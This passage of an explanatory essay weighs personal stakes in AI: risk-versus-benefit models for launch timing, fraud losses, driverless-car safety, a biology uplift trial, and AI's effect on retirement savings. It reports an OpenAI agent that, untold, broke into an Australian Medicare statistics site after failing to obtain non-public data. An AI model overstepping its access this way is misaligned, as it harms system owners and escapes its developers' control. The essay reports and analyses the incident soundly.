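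The rule gives no value to the years before the launch, and it counts surviving the launch as a success whether the person then lives for 10 years or 1,000. It also ignores discounting. It assumes that p falls because people wait, but a badly run pause might leave the risk unchanged or increase it. Most importantly, it assumes that a successful launch is worth living to see. Somebody who expects little from advanced AI has no reason to accept any risk for it, even at age 80.

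Old and young people disagree only about safety measures that delay the launch. If extra researchers or better tests could reduce the risk without delaying it, both groups would gain. The 80-year-old who wants AI tomorrow still has a personal stake in AI safety, since he would be alive for the launch and would much rather face a 5% risk than a 20% one.

### Would riches be worth the risk?

Advanced AI could make a selfish person rich as well as extend their life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He finds that the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer.

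He starts from the value of a statistical life in the US, about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is about $250,000 per year of life, or six times what the average American consumes in a year. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. If each doubling of consumption makes people equally better off, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would become 55 times richer and face a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and have faced a 4% chance of extinction.

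Jones says he made up the 1% figure for illustration. If it were 2% instead, the best choice would be never to use the AI, even in the first case. In his second model, he avoids relying on this figure by calculating the largest one-off risk of extinction worth taking. He compares ordinary growth of 2% a year with growth of 10% and with unlimited wealth. He also considers an AI that halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

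| How much each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer life | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and longer life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About as much as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half as much as the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

The limit for unlimited wealth is only 7.1% because even infinite consumption adds little to the value of a year of life. In that row, if a year at today's American standard is worth 6 units, a year of infinite consumption is worth 7. Moving from 6 to 7 immediately and permanently would justify a risk of up to one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth would eventually bring people part of the way to 7 anyway, which halves the limit.

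The value of longer life has no such ceiling in the model, because each extra year is worth as much as the one before. Jones describes life extension and extinction risk as being in the same units, because one adds years of life and the other takes them away. His model implies that poor people should accept more risk for money than rich people should, since an extra dollar does more for them. For a comfortable person in a rich country, though, wealth is a weak reason to hurry, so the selfish case for haste depends almost entirely on medical advances.

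### An argument against delay

Many longtermists argue that, for the sake of future lives, even a small reduction in the probability of extinction is worth a long delay to AI. One opponent of delay replies that this argument fits an asteroid better than AI. An asteroid would leave nothing behind, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity might build a civilisation, perhaps with conscious minds whose lives were as valuable as ours. If so, preferring a human future to an AI one would be favouritism towards our own species.

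On this argument, the only remaining harm is to people alive today, who also lose from delay because some of them will die before AI can cure them. The opponent concludes that people who put the risk of extinction below about 15% have good personal reasons to want AI sooner, while those who put it above 50%, or who are unusually cautious, have reason to wait.

Critics answer that nobody has shown that AI systems would be conscious or would care about anything worthwhile. That dispute matters to someone choosing between possible futures for the universe, but it doesn't address the selfish part of the argument, because a selfish person would be dead either way.

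A man in his mid-twenties argued that slowing AI down was a great deal for him because his chance of dying naturally in the next 20 years was so low. His opponent replied that a typical American man of 25 has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, about the same as his own estimate of the chance that AI would kill him in the next 20 years. The younger man then put his own risk of dying over that period at between 1.5% and 3%. Chronic illness, which AI could do most to cure, made up at most 1 percentage point of that. Accidents and suicide made up most of the rest, and he was less sure that AI would prevent those.

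Which deaths count against waiting for safer AI depends on what a selfish person wants. If he only wants to be alive at 45, the only deaths that count are those that earlier AI would have prevented. If he hopes to live for centuries, dying of any cause before the launch would end that chance, so even a car crash that no AI could have stopped counts.

Neither man's comparison settles when to launch, because that depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk. A person who wanted the benefits would gain nothing by waiting if the risk would stay at 15% regardless, but almost anyone under 70 should wait one more year if that would eliminate a 2% risk. The younger man partly conceded this. He said he could see the selfish case for launching AI in two years with a 2% chance of killing everyone, rather than pausing for 20 years to reduce the chance to 1%. Under the marginal rule, going ahead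 is narrowly better for a 25-year-old, who would need the risk to fall by about 0.06 percentage points a year to justify waiting, while the pause would reduce it by 0.05.

### Planning to live for centuries

In *Prudential Longtermism*, the philosophers Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that what happens more than 100 years from now may matter most even to someone who cares only about themselves, because that person might still be alive then. Prudential longtermism is true of a person if our acts affect that person's expected well-being mainly through what happens after those 100 years.

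The argument needs only a modest chance that ageing has a cure. Suppose the person is 30 and would normally live another 50 years. If a treatment stopped them ageing, they would keep the 0.13% yearly death rate of an American in their early thirties and could expect to live about 770 years. (The figure is lower than Bostrom's 1,400 because he uses a lower death rate.) About 94 of those years would fall within the next century and 676 after it. If q is the chance that the treatment works for this person, the far future holds more of their expected life when

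**676 × q > 94 × q + 50 × (1 − q)**

which is true when q is above about 8%.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also defend a stronger version, in which the far future matters thousands of times more than the next century. This version relies on uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as a computer simulation, perhaps in many copies, because a cure for ageing would still leave people to die in accidents. Philosophers dispute whether a copy's happiness would be good for the original person, but a reader who doubts it can accept the 8% calculation without accepting the stronger claim.

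"Prudential Longtermism" argues that people who accept prudential longtermism should support research into life extension and be willing to take greater existential risks with AI than other longtermists, because faster AI progress probably improves the chance that life extension arrives in time for them. It adds that avoiding an early death also becomes more important, since a person who dies young might lose centuries of life.

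A person who hopes to live for centuries can postpone most planning for that life, such as pensions and careers, but has less reason to postpone precautions against dying early. They will find out within a normal lifetime whether they are going to live that long, and almost anything they might do for their well-being in the year 2900 can wait until then. Planning for it now could waste part of the only life they are sure to have. But someone who dies at 60, whether of heart disease or in an AI catastrophe, cannot go back and take better precautions. Taking those precautions may just be ordinary prudence, but what we call it doesn't affect the choice. The hope of a very long life gives a person a reason to want AI soon and also a reason to make sure that it doesn't kill them.

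### If AI does not cure ageing

All of these arguments for haste assume that superintelligence would greatly extend the lives of people who are already adults, but it might not. New treatments have to go through long trials, as Bostrom points out when he discusses AI systems that fall just short of AGI. Gustafsson and Kosonen mention evidence that people may need anti-ageing treatment while they are very young, in which case it may already be too late for today's adults. The treatments could also be so expensive, or so tightly controlled, that most people never get them.

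We can add this doubt to the go/no-go model. Suppose a successful launch gives a person 1,400 years if AI cures ageing and leaves them with their ordinary 40 if it doesn't. The highest risk at which launching still helps is then:

| Chance that AI cures ageing for this person | No discounting | 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, even a 1% chance of a cure seems to justify a 25% risk of death, because there are 1,400 years to gain. But for someone impatient and sceptical, with a 3% discount rate and a 10% chance of a cure, the highest acceptable risk is 7%, which is below some researchers' estimates of AI risk. These figures leave out other improvements AI might bring, such as better health before old age, which would raise the acceptable risk somewhat.

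Medicine might also cure ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that this would change the best date to launch it. If people became confident that within five years medicine would slow age-related decline by 90%, they could wait 50 years for a safer AI and run a smaller risk of dying in that time than they now run in ten years. Critics complain that he treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Some would also count cryonics, the freezing of a body or brain after death in the hope of reviving it later. Nobody has yet revived a frozen person, but if cryonics worked, dying before the launch would not have to be final.

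Some people don't want to live for centuries. Bostrom considers the view that a life is complete at about 70 and further years add little. A person who believes this should want a later launch, especially if they are young and still have many of those 70 years ahead of them. Bostrom suspects that the view reflects the illness and loneliness that often come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but it doesn't show that they would want another thousand years.

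### Outcomes worse than death

Several critics object that Bostrom's models treat death as the worst that can happen. A technology that could keep people healthy for centuries could also make them suffer for that long. Some critics worry more about a system that obeys a small group, who could then do whatever they liked to everyone else, than about one that disobeys everybody. Others reply that powerful people would have no economic reason to enslave anybody once machines did all work better than people, though that would not stop someone who enjoyed domination or cruelty.

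Even a small chance of such an outcome could make waiting the better choice for a selfish person. Suppose a launch leads either to 1,400 good years or to 1,400 terrible ones. If a terrible year is as bad as a good year is good, launching is better than an ordinary 40 years as long as the chance of the terrible outcome is below 49%. That limit falls to 9% if a terrible year is ten times as bad, and to 1% if it is a hundred times as bad. The 97% figure therefore depends on leaving these outcomes out. This doesn't establish that a selfish person should wait, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome and people disagree about how bad such a life would be.

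An 80-year-old has few ordinary years to lose in a catastrophe that kills him, but he has as much to fear as a young man from an AI that keeps him alive to suffer. Alignment alone would not remove this danger, because a system that did exactly what its developers intended would protect other people only if the developers wished them well.

### Counting children and parents

A person who counts their family's losses as their own may want a different launch date. If the AI again adds 20 years to everybody's life, a grandfather with 9 years left who considers only himself gains from a launch at any risk below 69%. If he cares equally about one grandchild with 50 years left, they have 59 years between them and would have 99 after a successful launch, so his limit falls to 40%. With two such grandchildren, it falls to 36%.

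Caring about an older relative can also make a younger person accept more risk. The grandchild would accept a risk of up to 29% for their own sake alone, but up to 40% if they cared equally about the grandfather. Bostrom thinks such concerns may roughly cancel out across the population, because people love their parents as well as their children, but they may not cancel out within a single household. For example, an 80-year-old widow with five grandchildren has a strong family reason to want a slower, safer launch, while a childless 30-year-old man whose parents are both seriously ill may want a faster launch than he would choose for himself.

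## What can AI do to my safety and security short of a global catastrophe?

Nobody has built a superintelligence yet, but AI already in use can harm people in smaller ways. Criminals use it to steal, and it can break into computer systems, crash a car or give bad medical advice. It might also help somebody make a biological weapon. Some of these harms are easier to estimate than the chance of extinction, because they appear in crime reports and crash records.

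### Fraud

A scammer can use AI to copy a person's voice and then phone that person's mother to ask for money. Scammers also fake videos of celebrities recommending investments, and use chatbots to hold thousands of different conversations with possible victims.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, was the first in the series to count AI-related losses separately. Of about a million complaints, 22,364 mentioned AI, and these accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The FTC, the American consumer protection agency, received 3 million fraud reports in 2025 but gives no separate figure for AI. Some cases may appear in both agencies' totals, so the two shouldn't be added together.

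The table divides each total by the roughly 270 million adults in the United States.

| Losses in 2025 | Total | Per adult |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime (FBI) | $20.9 billion | $77 |
| Investment scams (FBI) | $8.6 billion | $32 |
| Complaints that mention AI (FBI) | $893 million | $3.31 |
| Calls from a "relative in distress" (FBI) | $5 million | 2 cents |
| All fraud (FTC) | $15.9 billion | $59 |

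The FBI's figures include businesses and some victims abroad, so they slightly overstate what an American adult reports losing. But the $3.31 figure for AI is probably too low, because many victims don't know the scammer used AI. The FBI makes this point about investment scams, where only $632 million of the losses came from complaints that mentioned AI.

Even if every scammer used AI, AI would not be responsible for the whole $77, since people ran the same scams without it. Reported losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. If AI caused that entire increase, it cost the average adult an extra $16.

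Most victims never report their losses. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) adjusts for this by multiplying the FBI's figures by 7.1, which raises AI-related losses to $6.3 billion, or $23 per adult. The federation describes the $6.3 billion as additional to its $148 billion total, but that total already includes the complaints the FBI labels as AI-related.

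The multiplier is very uncertain. For people aged 60 and over, the FTC's estimates of true losses in 2024 range from $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says*. GAO, Congress's auditor, recommended a government-wide estimate, but the FBI disagreed. A few dollars a year is therefore a reasonable minimum for what AI fraud costs an average adult, but the true figure could exceed $100 if AI caused all of last year's increase and the multiplier is right.

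### Who loses most

Hardly anyone loses the average amount, because most people lose nothing in a given year and a few lose their savings. People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion in 2025, 59% more than in 2024. That averages about $94 for each American of that age, but more than 12,000 of them, or roughly one in 6,600, lost over $100,000.

Older people made 14% of the complaints that mentioned AI but had 39% of the losses, an average of about $112,000 per complaint. Many retired people have savings but no wages to replace them if they are stolen, so the same loss can harm them more than it would a younger person.

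A family can protect itself against voice-cloning scams by agreeing on a code word that a caller must give before anyone sends money. But reported losses to distress calls are so small that this saves an average adult only about 2 cents a year, or 13 cents with the 7.1 multiplier. Agreeing on a code word takes only a few minutes, and it is worth more to a family with a grandparent who has savings and tends to trust callers.

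The safest response to anyone who calls asking for an urgent payment is to hang up and call back on a number you already have, since the caller might be an impostor. This wider rule would protect more money because it would stop many of the callers who claim to be from a computer company or the government. Those callers took $2.9 billion in 2025, or about $11 per adult. The rule would do little against investment scams, which often begin with a friendly message and continue for weeks. The best protection against those is to refuse any investment suggested by someone who first contacted you online.

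Victims should also report a theft immediately. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze stolen money in 3,900 cases, and the banks froze 58% of it.

Safer AI could prevent only some of this fraud. A chatbot that does what its user wants would be as useful to a scammer as to anyone else, so alignment alone wouldn't help. Developers can refuse to clone a voice without its owner's consent, but criminals can move to a less careful product. Police and banks can stop a scam whether or not it uses AI. In 2025, an FBI operation warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom had not realised anything was wrong. The FBI estimates this saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each.

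Getting money back afterwards is much harder. Since 2024, the FTC has used a new rule against impersonation to win more than $70 million for victims, but people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025 alone.

### Attacks on services people depend on

An AI system can also affect people who have never used it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website holding statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Nobody had told it to break in, and it was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the incident through government emails and text messages.

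The agent opened non-public files, including parts of the site's programs and settings. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the site held combined statistics and no individual records, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*.

Australians have lost far more health data to ordinary criminals. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that a 2024 attack on MediSecure, an electronic prescription company, exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people. That is nearly half the country's population.

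Even so, the response to the Medicare breach was slow:

- **19 June:** The agent broke into the site, and the government didn't notice.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of past training and test runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a government inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the message a day and a half later.
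- **15 September:** Government security staff confirmed that the site had a weakness.
- **24 September:** Australians learned about the breach, more than three months after it happened.

The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

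Several measures could have helped, though an Australian patient could not have taken any of them. Two are AI safety work. Better alignment might have produced an agent that stopped when the site refused its request, and stronger controls during training might have kept it away from real government systems. Outside AI safety, a more secure website would have kept out both the agent and human criminals, and a legal deadline for reporting would have warned officials earlier.

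An attack that shut down a hospital or a power grid would do more harm than one that exposed statistics. Criminals already attack hospitals with ransomware, software that locks an organisation's computers until it pays. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, and healthcare was among the sectors hit hardest by the most common types. Only 16 of those complaints mentioned AI, which is weak evidence that AI played little part, because victims usually can't tell how the attacker wrote the software.

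Reported ransomware losses came to $32 million, about 12 cents per adult, but that figure usually excludes lost business and repairs. It also excludes the harm to patients when hospitals postpone operations. Backups and prompt software updates are the main protection, whether or not attackers use AI. A household can also keep spare medicine, a printed list of prescriptions, water and a torch, which cost little and are just as useful after a storm.

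### Driverless cars

Some AI systems already appear to make people safer. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, compared driverless taxis run by the company Waymo with human drivers in four American cities from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read descriptions of the driverless crashes and counted those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

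Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that injury crashes were 81% less common for Waymo's robotaxis than for human drivers. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes of all kinds in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but did slightly worse than human drivers in Austin, where the sample was small.

The study has important limits. Waymo's result is based on 64 crashes over about 50 million miles. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that the cars didn't use freeways during the study and often travelled empty, which reduces the number of people a crash can injure. The study also lacked mileage figures for other companies, so Waymo's good result is no evidence that a rival's car is safe.

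Waymo's more recent figures cover 220 million miles up to March 2026. It reports 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. EVwire puts the difference at 45 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 48. Deaths alone are too rare for a firm comparison, since American drivers cause roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, or fewer than three over 220 million miles.

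If Waymo's figures are right, replacing 1,000 miles a year of average human driving with its taxis would reduce a person's yearly chance of being in a serious crash by about 1 in 5,000. A careful driver would gain less, because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A driver who crashes half as often as average would still crash more often than Waymo across the four cities, but less often in San Francisco.

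People outside the car benefit too. Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Pedestrians therefore have a selfish reason to want more of these cars on the road, as long as the cars keep this advantage in new cities and on faster roads.

Ordinary product law provides much of the safety oversight for self-driving cars. CBT News notes that Waymo has had several recent recalls and that federal officials have looked into specific incidents. The insurers' institute wants a national system for reporting crashes and mileage, which would help people compare companies before choosing a ride. These are AI safety measures too, but they don't require knowing how to control a superintelligence.

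### Medical advice

Medical chatbots are harder to judge because they give most of their advice in private, and nobody counts the people they help or harm as carefully as police count crashes. A chatbot can explain a test result at midnight or persuade someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. It can also falsely reassure someone who needs urgent care or suggest a dangerous dose.

Whether a chatbot's medical advice helps someone depends on what they would have done without it. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time about whether someone needs urgent care. A person who would otherwise guess correctly 75% of the time is better off using it, but a person who would otherwise call a nurse with 95% accuracy is worse off. The type of mistake also matters, since an unnecessary trip to hospital wastes an afternoon, while a missed heart attack can be fatal.

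A chatbot's high score on a medical exam doesn't show how well patients will do with it, because they may leave out an important symptom or fail to notice a wrong answer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) found evidence of a similar problem in a biology laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, they gave some beginners access to chatbots chosen for their strong results on biology tests. The chatbots often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners with chatbots requested the right ones about as often as beginners with only the internet.

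Better alignment could make a chatbot more likely to express uncertainty and less likely to tell users what they want to hear. Medical regulators can also require testing, and courts can make companies pay for harm. Meanwhile, a person can get much of the benefit at little risk by using a chatbot to prepare questions for a doctor, checking any change of medicine with a pharmacist, and never delaying an emergency call to consult the chatbot.

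### Help with biological weapons

Hong and colleagues tested whether chatbots could help untrained people make viruses. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no chatbots. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that companies use to block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

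Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Chance easily explains the difference, so the trial found no sign that chatbots helped beginners finish the work.

But so few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Its results are consistent with chatbots reducing the chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. When the researchers later combined all the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots also tended to complete more of the steps before they failed.

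The trial is good evidence that the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into capable virologists. It can't rule out a larger effect, because newer models may help more, people may get better at using them, and a terrorist group might include a trained biologist or spend years on the work. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which most terrorists don't, and making a virus is only part of making a weapon.

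A very unlikely attack can matter as much to one person as a common crime. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a deliberate outbreak that kills one person in 1,000. Each person's yearly risk of dying in one is then one in a million, which is worth $10 to avoid if we value a life at $10 million. If AI made such an attack 1.4 times as likely, it would add $4 a year to that cost, slightly more than the reported loss per person from AI fraud. If the outbreak killed one person in 100, AI would add $40. These chances are invented, and success on a laboratory task is a poor guide to the chance of an attack.

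AI safety addresses this risk more directly than it addresses fraud. Developers can test models for dangerous biological knowledge and block requests for it, although one company's filter doesn't affect a rival's model. Governments can require companies that sell DNA to check their orders, and pay for vaccines and early detection of disease. Those measures would work against an attacker who had never used a chatbot, and some would help in a natural pandemic.

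A household can reduce its exposure to an attack by keeping well-fitting masks and enough food and medicine to stay at home for a few weeks, though it can't make an attack less likely. If these supplies halved the risk in the milder example, including the risk AI adds, they would be worth about $28 a year to a family of four.

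## How much of my savings depends on AI, and would safer AI protect them?

Many people own shares in AI companies through a retirement account without ever having chosen to buy them. Usually the account holds an index fund, which buys shares in every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies.

Most index funds invest in companies in proportion to their size, so a company worth ten times as much as another gets ten times as much of the fund's money. When investors became enthusiastic about AI and drove up the share price of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, Nvidia became a larger part of these funds without any saver deciding to buy more.

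CNN reports that by 20 November 2026, the ten largest stocks made up about 40% of the S&P 500's value, and eight of the ten were technology stocks. The ten largest made up 29% at the peak of the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in 2000.

Many Americans save for retirement in a 401(k), an account arranged by their employer, and hold a target-date fund inside it. Savers pick a fund labelled with the year they expect to retire, and its managers gradually move the money from shares into bonds as that year approaches. The share portion often consists of index funds. About two-thirds of 401(k) savers at Fidelity, a large American provider, keep all their savings in target-date funds, according to UA.News' *In the US, ten stocks account for 39%*, which summarises a Fortune article. These savers also invested in AI when they chose a fund by retirement date.

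The table shows how much a $100,000 investment would lose if the ten largest stocks halved in price and all other prices stayed the same. CNN gives the mixed portfolio as an example of moderate risk, and I assume its American shares are in an S&P 500 fund.

| Where the $100,000 is | Amount in the ten largest | Loss if they halve |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index fund | $40,000 | $20,000 |
| 45% American shares, 15% foreign shares, 35% bonds, 5% cash | $18,000 | $9,000 |
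| Fund holding equal amounts of all 500 companies | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Equal-weight funds, like the one in the bottom row, often charge higher fees and tend to do worse when the largest companies are leading the market (Money Talks News, 2026).

The 40% figure is only a rough measure of how much a fund depends on AI, because some of the ten largest companies would easily survive an AI slump and some smaller ones would struggle. Shares outside the top ten would probably fall too. If the ten largest companies lost half their value and the rest of the S&P 500 fell by 10%, the loss in the top row would be $26,000.

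People with a traditional pension, in which the employer promises a fixed income, are better protected. Their pension fund may own the same shares, but the employer normally has to make up a shortfall before the pensioner loses anything.

### The sell-off of November 2026

The S&P 500 reached a record high on 6 October 2026. On 5 November it fell about 4.4%, after Democratic gains in Congress made investors worry about new obstacles to building data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. On 20 November it fell another 3.7%, which put it more than 10% below the record, according to WLRN's *S&P 500 sinks 3.7% and the Nasdaq composite goes negative* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell 13.8% that day. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before. Shares in other suppliers to the AI boom also fell, including Corning, which makes optical products, and the energy company Bloom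 Energy.

Stocks soon recovered part of their losses. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and the company's shares rose 31.5% that day. The S&P 500 rose 4.7%, its best day since April 2025, according to International Business Times' *S&P 500 Slips 0.8% as Nvidia Gives Back Part of Huang Rally*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *'Doesn't answer the big questions'* that the stock market was still worth $5 trillion less than at its peak. On 2 December, the S&P 500 closed at 7,401 (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues*, 2026), about 7% above its close on 20 November.

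A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund on 6 October had less than $90,000 on 20 November and roughly $95,000 on 2 December. A 35-year-old could ignore the drop, but a retiree who had to sell shares on 20 November to pay bills sold about 7% more of them than they would have on 2 December, and so had fewer left when prices recovered. Keeping a year or two of planned spending in cash or bonds is a common way to avoid this.

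The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) attributes the November fall to the election results, the leadership crisis at Nvidia and worries about circular financing. In circular financing, a chipmaker might invest $1 billion in a young AI company, which then spends it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker records a sale, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything. HeadTopics' *S&P 500 falls 10% into correction as AI stock sell-off deepens* adds high share prices, heavy borrowing, an expected rise in interest rates, and new governors in Texas and Georgia who had vowed to stop data-centre construction.

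Nobody can be certain why millions of people sold. The jump on the day Huang returned is good evidence that Nvidia's leadership mattered. It is harder to judge how much the other causes mattered, but none of them was an AI system doing harm.

### The Federal Reserve's warning

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, published its twice-yearly *Financial Stability Report* on 13 November, in the middle of the sell-off. In its survey of people who work in finance, 20 of 23 respondents (87%) named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring, according to Schroeder (2026), in *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system*. The sample was small, and respondents answered in September and October, before the trouble at Nvidia.

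The Federal Reserve's borrowing data are stronger evidence. By October 2026, companies had issued $680 billion of debt that year for data centres and other advanced computing, about five times the total for all of 2023. Such borrowing made up nearly a third of new debt from financially sound companies outside the finance industry, up from less than 6% three years earlier. The companies' commitments could exceed $3 trillion, counting guarantees and leases that had not yet begun.

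Those debts could spread losses to people who own no AI shares. Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion at stake in technology firms, data-centre developers and the power companies that supply them. If AI companies earned too little to repay their debts, banks might lend less to everyone else. The Federal Reserve also said that the biggest technology firms might be able to absorb the losses from a downturn, which would limit the damage.

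### Would safer AI have prevented these losses?

Safer AI would do little for a saver whose shares were overpriced. The main remedy is to own fewer of them. A chatbot can do exactly what its users want and still earn less than investors expected. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" for AI companies. By 1 December the S&P 500 cost about 17 times its companies' expected yearly profits, the lowest multiple since 2023, but that is cheap only if the profits arrive. Trustworthy products might bring in more customers, as the later section on careers and business discusses.

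Political limits on AI can also cause losses. Safer AI might reduce them, because fewer frightening incidents would probably mean less demand for strict laws. But the fall on 5 November followed fears about data-centre construction, and people can object to a data centre near their homes even if the AI it runs is safe.

AI safety would help most if an AI system itself caused the loss. An AI-assisted attack might shut down a payment network or a stock exchange. Trading programs built on similar models might all sell at once and turn a small fall into a crash. In the Federal Reserve's survey, 43% of respondents named cyberattacks as a risk, up from 20% in the spring. The 87% who named AI had various worries, including cyberattacks, borrowing and disappointing profits, and not all of these are about AI safety.

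The stock market rose despite the safety incidents of 2026. The S&P 500 set its record 12 days after Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare website, and more than two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that investors didn't care, because the index might have risen further without those incidents. OpenAI also had no publicly traded shares to fall. A better test would compare AI companies' shares with the rest of the market in the hours after each piece of news.

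Even a careful test of those incidents would reveal little about a larger one. Neither break-in destroyed a big company's business or led a government to shut down the company's main product. A share price may hardly move after ten minor accidents and then collapse after one that kills people.

### When safety rules cost shareholders money

A law that delays new AI systems could make people safer but shrink their retirement savings. The 5 November fall gives an idea of how much. A saver with $100,000 in an S&P 500 fund lost about $4,400 that day, when investors had only begun to expect new obstacles for the industry.

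A major accident would plausibly cost shareholders more than safety rules would, as defenders of the rules usually reply, but the probability of the accident matters as much as the size of the loss. Suppose a safety law permanently takes 4%, or $4,000, off the value of a $100,000 fund, and reduces the chance of an accident that would halve the fund. The law pays for itself financially only if it reduces that chance by at least 8 percentage points, since 8% of $50,000 is $4,000. A law that reduced the chance from 5% to 1% would lose the saver money on average.

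The answer can change when savers also count the risk to their own lives. If a saver values avoiding death at $10 million, a 1-in-2,500 reduction in the chance of dying is worth $4,000. A saver who faces a 5% chance of being killed by AI should therefore accept the law if it cuts that risk by even 1%. If the chance is 1 in 1,100, the low estimate derived earlier from the superforecasters' answers, the law would have to cut the risk by nearly half to be worth accepting.

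However, the same law costs wealthier people more. A person with $1 million in the fund would lose $40,000, so the law must reduce their risk of death ten times as much to be worth it, unless they also value their life more highly because they are richer. A person with no savings has none to lose when shares fall, but could still lose their job in a slump.

Share prices also give companies too little reason to be careful, because the law normally limits a shareholder's loss to the value of the shares. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its shareholders could lose $1 trillion, and other people would bear the remaining $4 trillion.

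An index fund partly corrects this, because its owners also own the banks, shops and hospital companies that would suffer the damage. They have more reason to want caution than someone who owns shares only in the AI company. But they still don't bear the harm to people, governments and businesses outside the index.

### Why money cannot insure against extinction

Insurance can't protect people against human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. Gold, farmland and shares in AI companies wouldn't help either with no one alive to use them. The only financial way to prepare is to spend more beforehand, which may make the remaining years more enjoyable but wouldn't prevent extinction.

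Life insurers would also struggle after a catastrophe that most people survived. Fewer than 1% of Americans die in a normal year, so if AI killed 10% of them at once, insurers would face more than ten years' worth of claims, and many probably couldn't pay. Life insurance is still useful to a parent who might die in an ordinary accident, whether or not AI is involved.

Smaller AI losses are easier to insure, but cover varies from one policy to another. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can add to a business's general liability policy to exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or other material. This matters to ordinary people mainly because they could be the ones harmed. If an uninsured company's chatbot causes an injury and the company cannot pay, the injured person may win in court and still receive no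 money.

Safer AI would make losses from AI failures cheaper to insure. Insurers can price cover for frequent, separate accidents, such as car crashes, because only a few customers claim each year and the others' premiums cover those claims. They have more trouble pricing cover for a fault in a popular AI model, which could harm thousands of customers on the same day.

### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

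If people expected AI to make them rich or kill them, they would have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this idea in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* to work out what investors in financial markets expect. Transformative AI here means AI that greatly speeds up economic growth.

People who expect to be much richer in 20 years want to borrow now and repay later, because an extra $100 means more to them today than it will when they are rich. People who expect to be dead by then also prefer to spend now. Either way, more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so lenders can charge more, and the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation) should rise.

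A simplified textbook formula puts the two possibilities together:

**real interest rate = impatience + (s × growth) + yearly chance of extinction**

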